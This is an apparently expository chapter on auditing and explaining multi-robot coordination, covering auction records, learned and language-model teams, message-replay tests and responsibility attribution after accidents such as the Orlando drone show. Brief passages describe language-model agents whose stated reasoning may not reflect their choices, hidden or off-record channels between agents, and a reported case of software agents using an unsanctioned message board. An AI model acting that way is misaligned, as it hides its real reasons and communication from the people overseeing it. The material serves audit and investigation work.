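Methods that compare plans can justify or criticise a result, but they do not report how the planner reached it. For example, if someone asks why Robot 2 waits, "Robot 2 does not have to wait" is a correct answer, but it leaves out why the planner made it wait. The plans with and without the wait were equally good, and the planner happened to return the one with the wait.

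For the late bid, the difference determines what the engineer repairs. If the operator asks CE-MRS why R1 is not on T1, its comparison of the two plans will suggest that R1 should have had T1, since nothing in the costs, capabilities or routes gives a reason against it. Only the auctioneer's record shows that the bid was late.

| Method | Evidence it needs | Answer about R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing plans | Costs, capabilities and routes | With R1 on T1 and R2 on T2, the tasks would take 20 robot minutes instead of 22 |
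| Reading the record | Bids, arrival times, closing time and award rule | R1's bid of 4 arrived after the close, so the auctioneer compared only 5 and 8 |
| Replaying the auction with the bid on time | The record and R2's unsent cost for T2 | R1 would have won T1, and R2 would have won T2 |

The replay connects the other two results by showing that the late bid caused the 2-minute loss. Comparing plans would not show whether the auction could have produced the better allocation, because CE-MRS builds the alternative plan with a planner that this fleet does not use.

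A justification may also overlook a fault that happened to do no harm. If R2's bid for T1 had been late instead of R1's, R1 would still have won T1 and the fleet would have finished in 20 robot minutes. Comparing this allocation with the alternatives would confirm that it was the best. Only the record would show the late message, and a similar delay might slow the fleet on another day.

A system can justify a bad result with true statements. Suppose R1's owner complains about losing T1, and the system replies that R2 would refuse to swap because its work would rise from 5 minutes to 6. The numbers are right, but nobody consulted R2 about a swap, and its preference did not affect the award. The owner might accept the answer and never look for the late bid.

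Routes raise the same problem. Bogatarkan describes a method for adding a robot to a fleet that is already moving, which keeps the existing routes where it can and changes only the waiting times. In one example, a fourth robot joins and the other three each wait for one step. A solver's explanation for one of these waits might be a collision that the wait prevents. But the wait also results from the fourth robot's arrival and the decision to keep the old routes, and a supervisor who wants fewer delays may need to change that decision.

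Operators need both kinds of answer. The history alone does not tell them whether to swap R1 and R2, and the comparison alone does not tell an engineer what to repair. The screen should keep the two apart, for example like this:

- **Recorded:** R1's bid of 4 for T1 arrived 0.3 seconds after the close (auctioneer's entry 6).
- **Calculated at 10:00:05:** Swapping R1 and R2 would save up to 2 robot minutes.

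The recorded line should link to its entry so that an auditor can check it. The calculated line should name the software version and the costs used to calculate it, because the same question may get a different answer an hour later. If the auctioneer has no record of receiving R1's bid, the first line should read "cause unknown". If the software instead gave the most plausible reason, it might report a network fault, and an engineer would replace R1's radio when the problem was its slow calculation. Reporting unknown causes is even more important for robots with learned policies, which have no written award rule to quote.

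## Robots that learn to coordinate or negotiate in natural language

The checks described so far rely on robots exchanging bids under a written rule. Robots that have learned to work together by trial and error may have neither bids nor a rule. Robots that run language models, which are programs that generate text, may decide who does what by talking to each other.

Replay still works for such robots in a narrow sense. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into an action or a probability for each possible action. If R1's maker stored the network, the observation and the random seed, an auditor can rerun the decision and get T2 again. In an auction, the auditor would compare the award with the rule in the contract. A learned policy has no rule besides the network, so the auditor can confirm that R1 ran the recorded network, but not that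 it chose well or as agreed. If the robots talk, the log may contain the full text of a message even though the message had no effect on the robot that received it.

### Teams that train together

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more of a numerical reward. Several robots can learn together this way, often using information about the whole team during training. Afterwards, each robot acts on its own observations. In a fleet trained this way, R1 might go to T2 without any announcement, bid or award.

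#### Summaries and answers to questions

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced ways to summarise a centrally controlled team's behaviour and answer "when", "why not" and "what" questions about it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Boggess, Kraus and Feng extended both kinds of explanation to robots that each run their own policy.

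Their summary is a Hasse diagram, which shows which tasks came before which. Suppose R1 does T2 and R2 does T1, then the two lift a pallet together (T4), while R3 does T3. The program builds the diagram in three steps:

1. It creates a node for each task and notes which robots took part.
2. It draws an arrow from each task to the next one that the same robot did, here from T1 to T4 and from T2 to T4.
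3. It removes any arrow that a longer path already implies. There are none in this case.

T3 has no arrow to or from the other tasks, because R3 did no other task. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes every task and preserves the order of each robot's tasks.

To answer "When do R1 and R2 lift the pallet?", the program compares diagrams from many simulated runs. It describes each node by true-or-false features, such as "T1 completed", and searches for the shortest logical condition that separates the nodes where R1 and R2 lift the pallet from all the others. Here the answer would be roughly that T1 and T2 must be complete and T3 may need to be. For a "why not" question, the program looks for conditions that the successful runs met but the user's scenario does not. For a "what" question, it lists the tasks that came next.

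R3's work has nothing to do with the pallet, but the "may" appears because the diagram does not show whether T3 came before T4. Comparable clocks would show which came first. The "must" does not establish a cause either, because the program could report T1 as a requirement if R2 happened to do T1 on its way to the pallet in every simulated run.

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four simulated grid worlds. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, so it would have been little use to an operator. In a search-and-rescue world with nine robots and seven tasks, each diagram had only eight nodes, but 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams.

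In one study, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries, compared with 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each robot. Another 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better from the answers to all three types of question than from explanations merged from single robots. Neither study tested whether people would notice a wrong explanation.

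*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the answers from the 2022 method describe likely paths, not a particular run. An operator who asks why R1 is doing T2 this afternoon would learn what R1 usually does. A diagram of the recorded run would be better evidence, though it would show only the order of events.

#### Dividing the credit

Engineers can also calculate how much each robot contributed to a result. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average amount that a robot adds when it joins the team, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) gives the formula in this form:

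φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of robots, the sum covers every group C without robot i, |C| is the size of C, and v(C) is what C achieves.

Suppose, as before, that a human crew does any task that no robot takes and spends 15 minutes on each. Without the three robots, the crew would spend 45 minutes on the three tasks. Let v be the number of minutes a group of robots saves when all its bids arrive on time.

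| Group | Minutes saved |
|---|---|
| R1 | 11 |
| R2 | 10 |
| R3 | 7 |
| R1 and R2 | 20 |
| R1 and R3 | 17 |
| R2 and R3 | 16 |
| All three | 25 |

If R1 joins first, then R2, then R3, they add 11, 9 and 5 minutes. Averaging over all six orders gives R1, R2 and R3 credits of 10, 9 and 6 minutes, which total 25.

If R1's bid for T1 arrives late in every group that includes R1, the full team saves only 23 minutes, and the credits become about 7.67, 9.17 and 6.17. R1 loses 2.33 minutes of credit whether it sent the bid late or the network delayed it. The credit therefore measures how much the result depends on R1's presence, and an engineer cannot tell from it which component to repair.

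*Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), an early application to learned teams, acknowledges that the Shapley value is an average and cannot explain one specific action. It also takes a lot of computation. According to *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), there are 2^n − 1 groups to consider, which is 1,023 for ten robots and more than 10^30 for a hundred. A learned team has no table of values for these groups, so an engineer would have to simulate each one and decide whether a missing robot is removed or stands still in the aisle, which can change how much credit each robot gets. Researchers still use the Shapley value. For example, *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it for the features of an input as well as for players.

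### Robots that talk

Language models can divide work centrally or through dialogue. *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (2025) uses one central model because a growing dialogue eventually contains more text than a model can process. Dialogue works well for small disputes. In *GameChat* (Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra, 2025), simulated robots talk about which should go first through a doorway or intersection. The robot with the more urgent task always reached its goal first, compared with half the time without the method.

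#### A team that elects a leader

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DynaHMRC*, gave every robot its own language model. A team may include a fixed arm, a mobile robot with an arm, a mobile robot without one, and a drone. They work together as follows:

1. Each robot describes its abilities to the others.
2. Each robot proposes a plan for the team and gives a short speech on why it should lead.
3. The robots vote. After a tie, they see the count and vote again, and if several rounds produce no winner, a further language model picks the leader.
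4. Each robot chooses its own actions, one at a time, with the leader's plan as guidance. Sending a message is one of the possible actions, and a robot may address one teammate, several or all of them. At fixed intervals, the robots discuss their progress and the leader updates the plan.

An auditor could recount the votes but not derive them from a rule. There is also no award to look up, because the leader's plan only guides the robots. By default, each robot's planning memory holds only the last ten steps of feedback, messages and actions, so an owner who wants a permanent record has to copy them elsewhere.

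The robots' written reasoning also may not reflect how they chose their actions. To train a smaller model, Yu and colleagues collected successful runs and gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the prompt for each step and the action already chosen. GPT-4o then wrote reasoning to fit that action for each of the 30,390 training samples. The smaller model may still use its own reasoning when it chooses an action, but the reasoning could sound equally convincing if it did not.

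In simulations with all four types of robot and no changes during the task, teams using the smaller model succeeded in 96% of runs, teams using GPT-4o in 86%, and a central language-model planner in 56%. Robots using the smaller model sent an average of 1.5 messages each while working, compared with 3.9 for those using GPT-4o. The teams using the smaller model therefore succeeded more often but left less dialogue for an auditor to read. Yu and colleagues also report experiments on real robots.

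#### Proposals that a checker must approve

Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) gave the language models in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* no authority to move a robot. They tested the system in a laboratory with a four-legged robot with a camera and a small robot car without one. Both robots send their positions to a server, and the four-legged robot also sends pictures. The robots do not communicate with each other. One model on the server describes the scene, and another proposes an action such as driving around an obstacle.

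A separate program then calculates the region each robot could reach in the next 1.5 seconds, allowing for disturbances. It approves a command only if the robot's region avoids all obstacles, stays within a passable corridor, and does not overlap the other robot's region.

For every decision, the server logs the picture's identifier, the robots' states and timestamps, the prompt and the model's response, the calculated regions, the outcome and the command. It also records the models' identifiers, any random seeds and the full configuration. An investigator could reconstruct each decision from this log.

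In 65 seconds of operation, the checker approved motion in 39.8% of 1,953 decision cycles. At a stairwell, it approved motion in none of 361 cycles because the stairs lay outside the passable corridor, although no obstacle blocked the way. Dwedar and colleagues did not measure what happens without the checker, so these figures do not show how many of the models' proposals were dangerous. They report that the checker sometimes stopped the robots when they came too close to each other, but none of their four scenarios specifically tested this condition, which is the most important one for a fleet.

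The design allows about 1.2 seconds for a full pass through the system, mostly for the two models, but the system ran 30 cycles a second. Unless the server ran dozens of passes in parallel, most cycles must have reused an earlier proposal. The log should therefore record which proposal led to each command.

### What a transcript can prove

Readable dialogue is useful as an audit trail because a warehouse manager can follow it without special tools, and it can include conditions and refusals that a numeric bid such as "4 minutes" leaves out. It is also practical to keep. *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a memory module that records all dialogue between its agents and the feedback they receive.

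But the reason a robot gives for a choice may not be what caused it. Suppose R1, R2 and R3 assign tasks by conversation instead of by auction. R2 announces that it will take T1, and R1 answers that it will take T2 because R2 is closer to T1. The agreement sounds sensible even though R1 needs only 4 minutes for T1 and R2 needs 5. R1's model may have produced this answer because R2 spoke first, because R1's camera showed R2 already driving towards T1, or because the model favoured T2 from the start. The remark about distance is compatible with all three causes.

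Free text can also be too vague to check. *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) prompts robots in a parking lot to state their intentions in one or two sentences, using relative directions and no coordinates. "Going left" may be enough for a nearby robot, but an auditor cannot compare it precisely with a route. "I can wait" is also hard to check because it could be an offer or a promise.

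A transcript is therefore good evidence of what the robots told each other, but weak evidence of why they acted.

### Changing the message and replaying the decision

An engineer can test whether a message influenced a robot by changing or removing the message and replaying the decision. The idea predates language-model robots. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) recounts that in 2019 Lowe and colleagues distinguished signalling, where the message depends on the sender's state, from listening, where the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. Lowe and colleagues showed that common measures could confirm signalling even when the receiver ignored the message. In the same year, Jaques and colleagues measured how much a message shifted the receiver's choice.

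*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) applied such a test to teams of software agents doing simulated office work, such as approving payments. The last agent in each team could check a requirement before acting, act directly or do nothing. Zhu ran the other agents once, kept their output fixed, and gave the last agent the real message, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format. In teams of four, on tasks that the last agent could do safely without help, it broke a rule in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with no message.

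The placebo separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all. Removing messages also reduced the share of safe tasks that the agents completed, from 97% with the real messages to 56% with none. In another set of tasks, the last agent needed information that only the message contained, and the real message raised safe completion from 14.6% to 88.7%.

In a follow-up analysis, almost all the harm came from messages that recommended acting directly. The last agent broke the rule in 218 of the 219 cases with such a message, but in only 21 of them when Zhu replaced the message with neutral text. When the message recommended checking first, the agent broke the rule in none of 713 cases, compared with 39 when neutral text replaced the message.

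Zhu also repeated decisions with identical prompts, and the action still varied in 14 of 192 cases (7.3%). A single replay in which R1 picks a different task therefore proves little. Zhu's agents each took only one action in invented tasks, so the method is more relevant to robots than the percentages are.

To apply the test to R1, an engineer restores its model, memory, prompt and camera image from just before it chose T2, then replays the decision 20 times with each version of R2's message. The table gives invented results for two possible explanations.

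| R2's message | R1 chooses T1, if the message influenced it | R1 chooses T1, if the camera picture did |
|---|---|---|
| Real: R2 will take T1 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| None | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Altered: R2 will take T3 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The altered message tests whether R1 uses the content. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar check, which replaces a fact the sender holds and tests whether the receiver's answer matches the new one. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also changes a message's apparent sender, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of who sent them.

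To test R1's stated reason separately, the engineer can change the positions in R1's prompt so that R2 is farther from T1 than R1 is. If R1 still gives way and still claims that R2 is closer, distance was probably not why R1 gave way.

### Influence outside the recorded messages

Such a test must change the message and no other path between the agents, as Zhang and Emu require in their own experiments. This is hard to ensure among robots because one robot can affect another without a recorded message, which is called off-record influence. If R2 starts driving as it claims T1, R1 both receives the claim and sees the movement. If either would be enough to make R1 give way, R1 will still give way when only one is removed. The engineer has to test the decision without the message, without the movement, and with neither.

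| Path | Example | What to record | What to change in a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared space | R1 sees R2 heading for T1 | Positions of all robots, R1's sensor data | R2's position and movement |
| Learned signals | R2 slows down at a junction, and R1 has learned to go first | Speeds, raw signals, which policies trained together | The signal, replaced by one from another situation |
| Outside channels | R1 and R2 both read a file on a supplier's server | Network connections, versions of shared files | The contents of the file |

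Learned signals can be unreadable even when they pass through an official channel. Some language-model agents exchange internal numerical representations instead of words. Zhang and Emu audited this kind of channel on school-level maths problems. With one small model, adding the messages lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point. Messages produced for a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points, and replacing them with messages for the right problem recovered 5.17 of those points. An auditor who compared only the results with and without the channel might conclude that it had almost no effect.

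For outside channels, the owner can use ordinary network monitoring: list the connections each robot needs, block all others, and log the traffic on the permitted ones. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that software agents, not robots, had used an unsanctioned message board.

Robots can also make matching choices without communicating. If R1 and R2 run the same model, both may prefer T1 because of their shared training. This would not appear in network logs, so the record has to include each robot's model version.

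### Design choices and their costs

A robot can send a structured bid along with its free text. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), three modules, which control turning, moving and stopping, bid for control of one robot. Each writes one sentence of reasoning and then a number, and the highest bid wins. An auditor can use these numbers to confirm that the right module won, but can't check whether the numbers are justified, because the model picks them from a five-level scale with descriptions such as "useful" and "important". R1's bid of 4 minutes is easier to check because an engineer can compare it with the actual time.

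*FLEET* (2025) uses language models to split a job into tasks and score how well each robot suits each task. An ordinary auction or optimiser then assigns the tasks. The auction breaks ties by earliest finishing time, then by robot ID. An auditor can check this assignment like any other auction, but the breakdown needs a separate check because the auction can assign T1 and T2 perfectly even if the model leaves out T3. A fixed format also makes conditions harder to express, such as R1 offering to take T1 only if someone clears the aisle.

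Replaying a decision requires the exact model version, prompt and settings. The smaller model that Yu and colleagues trained has 4 billion parameters, which take up about 8 GB at two bytes each, so an owner can easily store every version. An owner usually can't keep a copy of a model that a provider hosts, and Zhu could not set the random seeds because the providers controlled them. Pinning a version also delays improvements until someone has tested the fleet with the new one. Engineers can make a model's output more repeatable by reducing its randomness, but Yu and colleagues kept some randomness so that their robots would explore different actions.

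The strongest of these measures is a rule-based program that must approve a commitment before it takes effect. Dwedar and colleagues use one for movement. For tasks, *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025) lets robots ask each other for help in ordinary language, but states their tasks and the team's rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions over time. A program can check a plan against such rules without interpreting the conversation.

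Instructions to the model are a weaker substitute. When Zhu told agents to check the requirements before acting, violations fell by 8.9 percentage points, but so did the completion of safe tasks. Telling them not to treat messages as authoritative reduced violations by 9.4 points and completion by 17.7.

A rule-based program adds delay and enforces only the rules that someone has written. Dwedar and colleagues' checker would let R1 drive to T2 as long as the route was safe, even though R1 should have had T1. A task register would be a simple addition for the three robots. They could discuss T1 freely, but a robot would hold the task only after the register had recorded its name, the competing offers and their arrival times. An auditor could again look up the award, but the fleet would again depend on a single program.

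## Reconstructing an accident and assigning responsibility

So far, the late bid has added 2 minutes to the fleet's robot time. Suppose it also leads to an injury. R1 loses T1, drives towards T2 and enters an aisle where a worker has bent down to pick up a parcel. R1 may enter this aisle if it has a clearance from either the fleet manager or the aisle's own traffic controller, and both have sent one. A monitoring program that watches the aisle through a camera must send a halt whenever a person steps in. The program sends no halt, and R1 hits the worker's ankle.

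*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) takes three questions from aviation and healthcare: what happened, why it happened and what weaknesses that reveals in the system, and how to prevent it from happening again. Who should pay is a separate question, and in aviation a separate body usually deals with it.

### From scattered logs to a sequence of events

The investigator first copies the storage of all three robots, the auctioneer, the fleet manager, the aisle controller and the monitoring program, before the robots overwrite the logs. The investigator should hash each copy in front of the parties, so that nobody can later dispute its contents, and note who handed it over. The investigator should also copy the settings, including those on any laptop that staff used to change them, because a supplier may install an update the next morning.

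Next, the investigator merges the logs into one order, using message references and entry numbers first and clock readings where those don't settle the order. R1's clock was between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds slow, so adding 0.5 seconds to its time stamps places each entry to within 0.1 seconds. If the corrected time stamps put R1 in the aisle 0.05 seconds before the camera first showed the worker, and no message connects the two events, the investigator should report their order as unknown.

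The investigator then compares the merged sequence with what should have happened. The earliest departure from the plan is R1's slow calculation of its bid, but the investigator has to keep looking to find the others. The missing halt message is the hardest to find because a message that was never sent has no entry. The investigator can detect it only with a list of what each program had to do and when.

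Replaying the accident with one or more events changed shows which of them made a difference. Suppose the replays give these results:

| Change | Does R1 still hit the worker? |
|---|---|
| R1's bid arrives on time | No, R1 goes to T1 by another route |
| The fleet manager sends no clearance | Yes |
| The aisle controller sends no clearance | Yes |
| Neither sends a clearance | No |
| The monitoring program sends the halt | No |

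An engineer who changed only one event at a time would conclude that neither clearance mattered. The last row also depends on the simulator, which has to include R1's braking distance because a halt that arrives when R1 is 20 cm from the worker may not prevent the injury.

Interviews can provide information that the logs lack. If someone had turned down the monitoring program's sensitivity after a week of false alarms, the log might contain the new setting but not the reason. Winfield and colleagues explain that safety teams usually keep what staff tell them from managers and out of disciplinary procedures, so that staff can speak openly. They also point out that an investigation within one organisation can usually examine only that organisation's own risks. This is a serious restriction in a mixed fleet, because the warehouse can interview the programmers who wrote R1's bidding software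 only if its contract with R1's maker allows it.

The final report should separate recorded events from inferences, list the missing evidence and recommend changes. Many investigators use what Winfield and colleagues call the Swiss cheese model, which treats safety as a series of imperfect defences, from alarms and training to management decisions and regulation. An accident happens when the holes in all of them line up. Here the investigator would ask why two programs could each admit R1 without checking for people, and why safety then depended on a single halt.

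### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew a light show with 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Soon after take-off, some of the drones collided, many fell, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The case is useful here because investigators had to reconstruct what hundreds of machines did, and because the important errors were in data the machines shared. It provides no evidence about auctions, since the drones followed a fixed choreography rather than negotiating.

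According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones would not accept the launch data during set-up for a 500-drone show. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, found all the drones on the network about five minutes before the show, and restarted the whole fleet. Every drone then showed green except two, which the crew removed. At take-off the layers of drones rose unevenly, and the collisions began as the drones moved to their first picture. Further investigation showed that nobody had sent the launch file with the final flight paths, so the green lights evidently did not depend on that file.

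The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026. Two local news reports, WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) and FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash*, describe its findings. The table combines these findings with those of the preliminary report.

| Shared setting or step | What investigators found | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Launch file | Not sent, according to the preliminary report | Drones lacked their final flight paths |
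| Centre of the show | About 5 metres from the intended place | The software gave drones the wrong paths, and some crossed during take-off |
| Heading | Wrong by about 7 degrees | The show moved about 18 metres closer to the spectators |
| Change to the centre | Reached only 498 of the 500 drones | Two drones had different positions |
| Virtual fence | 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre | Drones could stray further before reaching it |
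| Independent check | No formal process for one | The other errors went unnoticed |

Neither news report mentions the launch file, so it is unclear how much weight the final report gives it. According to the probable cause quoted by WDBO, the pilot failed to position the centre of the show over the drones' actual position.

A small error in a shared setting can have a large effect. Rotating a drone show by 7 degrees shifts every drone's path at once, and moves a point 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres. A drone's own log could show that it followed its path perfectly but not that the path began in the wrong place.

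The fence probably mattered less than its place in the list suggests. Sky Elements had reduced its fence standard from 5 metres to 1 metre 12 days earlier, and the pilot had not updated the laptop. According to FOX 35, the drone that hit the boy reached 66 mph (106 km/h) before it crossed the fence. At that speed, a drone flying straight outwards covers the extra 4 metres in about 0.14 seconds. A simulation could test whether the stricter fence would have protected the boy, but neither news report mentions one.

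#### Evidence from 500 machines

Each drone stored its data on a memory card. Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones and sent their cards to the NTSB's laboratory. Law enforcement recovered one more, and about five sank in the lake. That makes about 48, but FOX 35 reports that the pilot lost control of 43. The lower count may exclude the five in the lake. An investigator should still explain such a difference, because a drone missing from the count may have started the collisions.

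The company under investigation, Sky Elements, also handled most of the evidence. It was a party to the inquiry, along with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its own review of the logs first revealed the 7-degree error. The NTSB did not travel to the scene. It makes sense to involve operators because they know their systems best, but hashes held by an outsider are most useful when the operator under investigation handles the evidence.

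The pilot's interview gave investigators information that a memory card could not record. He had flown about 300 shows in three years, and he told them that "maybe another 5–10 minutes" and one more run through his checklist would have made the difference. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots. Only about 20% happened while the machines were running undisturbed, and many happened while people were fixing a problem. The last minutes before the Orlando show fit this pattern.

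He also told them that he let the show go on after the collisions because pausing it and recovering the drones in mid-air seemed more dangerous. The remaining drones landed safely. An investigator with only the command log would find no command at that point and might mistake his decision for a failure to react.

#### One pilot, or one missing check?

The stated probable cause names the pilot. Winfield and colleagues mention research on "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator takes the blame for errors only partly under their control. The term only partly fits here, because the pilot controlled these settings. But replacing him would still have left the company without an independent check. Sky Elements agreed with the findings and says it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification and locked flight settings.

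Assigning blame was a separate process. The FAA lists a 2025 licence suspension for a remote pilot who committed multiple safety violations during the show. The boy's mother sued the city and the company, and FOX 35 reports a confidential proposed settlement that still needs a judge's approval.

Other drone shows have failed both from shared causes and because of a single machine. In Melbourne in July 2023, a pilot launched 500 drones and saw that many were out of position. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reports that the ground station also showed errors, but the swarm automatically moved on to the show area (ATSB (2025)). More than 400 drones were lost. ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) recommends effective checklists and operators who know what data their system can give them.

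In Durham in March 2025, by contrast, one of 540 drones climbed out of its geofence to 196 metres. Its motors cut out as designed, and it landed 50 metres beyond the area the operator had kept clear. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to false position estimates. Investigators therefore needed that drone's own log, whereas in Orlando they needed the settings on the ground.

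### Degrees of responsibility

The usual test of whether something caused an accident is to ask whether the accident would have happened without it. In the example, neither clearance counts as a cause under this test, because R1 would have entered the aisle with either one alone, even though it could not have entered without at least one of them.

In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for that party's act alone to decide the outcome. If no such change exists, the degree is 0.

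- Without the fleet manager's clearance, R1 still enters. If the aisle controller had sent none either, the fleet manager's clearance would have decided the matter. That is one change, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2. The same goes for the aisle controller.
- A halt would have prevented the accident with everything else unchanged. Here k = 0, and the omission has a degree of 1.

The three degrees add up to 2, which is valid because each one measures how close a party was to deciding the outcome, not its share of the outcome.

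Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a version based on Halpern's later definition of a cause:

ρ = 1 / ( |X| + |W| )

X is a smallest set of events that would have prevented the harm had they all been different. W is a set of other events that the calculation keeps as they happened, and the bars mean the number of events in a set. For the clearances, X contains both and W is empty, which gives 1/2 again. W is needed when removing one event would trigger another. Suppose the aisle controller sends a clearance only if the fleet manager sends none. Without the fleet manager's clearance, the controller would send its own, and R1 would still enter. The calculation therefore keeps the fact that the controller sent nothing. X and W each contain one event, so the fleet manager's degree is 1/2.

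#### Shapley shares of the same accident

The Shapley value, described earlier as a way to divide credit, can also divide responsibility for an accident. The method considers every possible order of the two clearances and the missing halt, and in each order assigns responsibility to the event that completes the conditions for the accident. The missing halt does so in the four of six orders where it does not come first, and each clearance does so in one. The missing halt's share is therefore 2/3, and each clearance's is 1/6.

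R1's late bid was also necessary for the accident. Adding it to the list changes every Shapley share but none of the other degrees:

| Event | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share without the late bid | Shapley share with the late bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet manager's clearance | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Aisle controller's clearance | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Halt never sent | 1 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| R1's late bid | 1 | – | 5/12 |

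Shapley shares add up to 1, so an insurer can use them to split a bill, but the supplier of the monitoring program could cut its share from 67% to 42% by persuading the investigator to list one more cause. Degrees of responsibility do not have this weakness here, but they give no way to divide the bill. An engineer can use them more directly, since a degree of 1 means that changing that event alone would have prevented the accident.

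#### Causing harm and being at fault

The late bid has the same degree as the missing halt, but most people would find it absurd to blame R1's maker as much as the supplier of the monitoring program. The bid was one of thousands of ordinary events that happened to put R1 in that aisle. To determine fault, an investigator also has to ask what each party was obliged to do.

If the rules required the fleet manager and the aisle controller to check only that no other robot was in the aisle before giving clearance, and both did so, then they helped cause the accident without being at fault. The monitoring program, however, was required to send the halt and did not. A party can also be at fault without helping to cause the accident. If R3's brakes were overdue for inspection, its owner broke a rule, but R3 was nowhere near the accident.

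The answer depends on how the duties are written. If R1's maker promised bids within two seconds, it broke that promise, and the breach helped cause the injury. A court would probably ask whether a deadline meant to save time should count in a case about a worker's ankle, which no causal calculation can settle.

### Audita: calculating responsibility from a protected record

Audita is software that combines a tamper-evident record with both tests, causation and duty. It treats robots, programs and human supervisors alike, and works as follows:

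1. Every party signs its messages. Each message cites the earlier messages that it acts on and states the effect that the sender intends, such as "R1 enters the aisle". A recorder seals the messages with a Merkle tree.
2. After an accident, Audita checks the record and sorts the messages into certified, suspect (a signature or another check fails) and missing (another message or a receipt refers to them, but they are absent).
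3. The user defines the harm as a condition that the record can confirm, for example that R1 came within half a metre of the worker. Audita follows the citations back from there.
4. It discards commands whose intended effect never happened. If the fleet manager's clearance had got lost on the network, Audita would drop it at this point, and the aisle controller's clearance would score 1 instead of 1/2.
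5. It calculates the degrees of responsibility. Halts and other required messages that nobody sent count as events of their own.
6. It replays the accident without each proposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin set in advance.
7. It compares each party's conduct with a register of duties. The result lists, for each party, its duties, any breach, its degree of responsibility and the harm.

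When messages are missing, Audita reports a range. If someone deleted the aisle controller's clearance, Audita would report the fleet manager's degree of responsibility as "1/2 to 1", because the degree would be 1/2 if the message had existed and 1 if it had not.

Du and Chen prove several guarantees, the most important being that a party whose certified conduct met its registered duties can never be found at fault, even if others with valid keys conspire against it. The conspirators can still make that party a genuine cause of an accident. For example, the supplier of the aisle controller could program it to send a dangerous clearance only when R1 asks for one, which would make R1's harmless request a cause of the accident. Audita would report R1 as involved but not at fault, and would name the controller's departure from its declared standard.

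They also prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm. For example, the monitoring program could follow every rule and still mistake the worker for a stack of boxes.

#### The assumptions

All of this depends on three assumptions. First, the system must be exactly repeatable, which requires fixed model versions and random seeds. For models hosted by a provider, Audita uses repeated runs and statistics instead. Second, all influence between the parties must pass through the recorded messages. Third, signing keys must not be stolen, though their owners may misbehave in any way.

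The second assumption is hard to meet with robots because they share a floor. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, but Audita never assigned too much responsibility to anyone in 1,200 simulated incidents. Audita therefore misses some causes, and an investigator should read "no responsibility found" as applying only to the recorded messages.

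The citations need similar caution. Du and Chen treat a citation as an admission that the sender acted because of the cited message, but a robot that runs a language model might cite a message it ignored or leave out one that influenced it. A replay can expose a false citation but not a missing one, because Audita finds its candidates by following citations.

#### The results

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language-model programs that solved school-level arithmetic problems. A planner split the work, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. They used three sets of 480 cases and planted faults in some of them. The error in the table is the distance between the reported and true degrees of responsibility, so 0 is perfect.

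| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one event at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without its register of duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 |

A fleet could use only the version without the correct answers, since nobody has those answers in a warehouse. This version did slightly better because the one with the answers counted a wrong sum as a breach even when the solver had followed every rule, and the benchmark did not.

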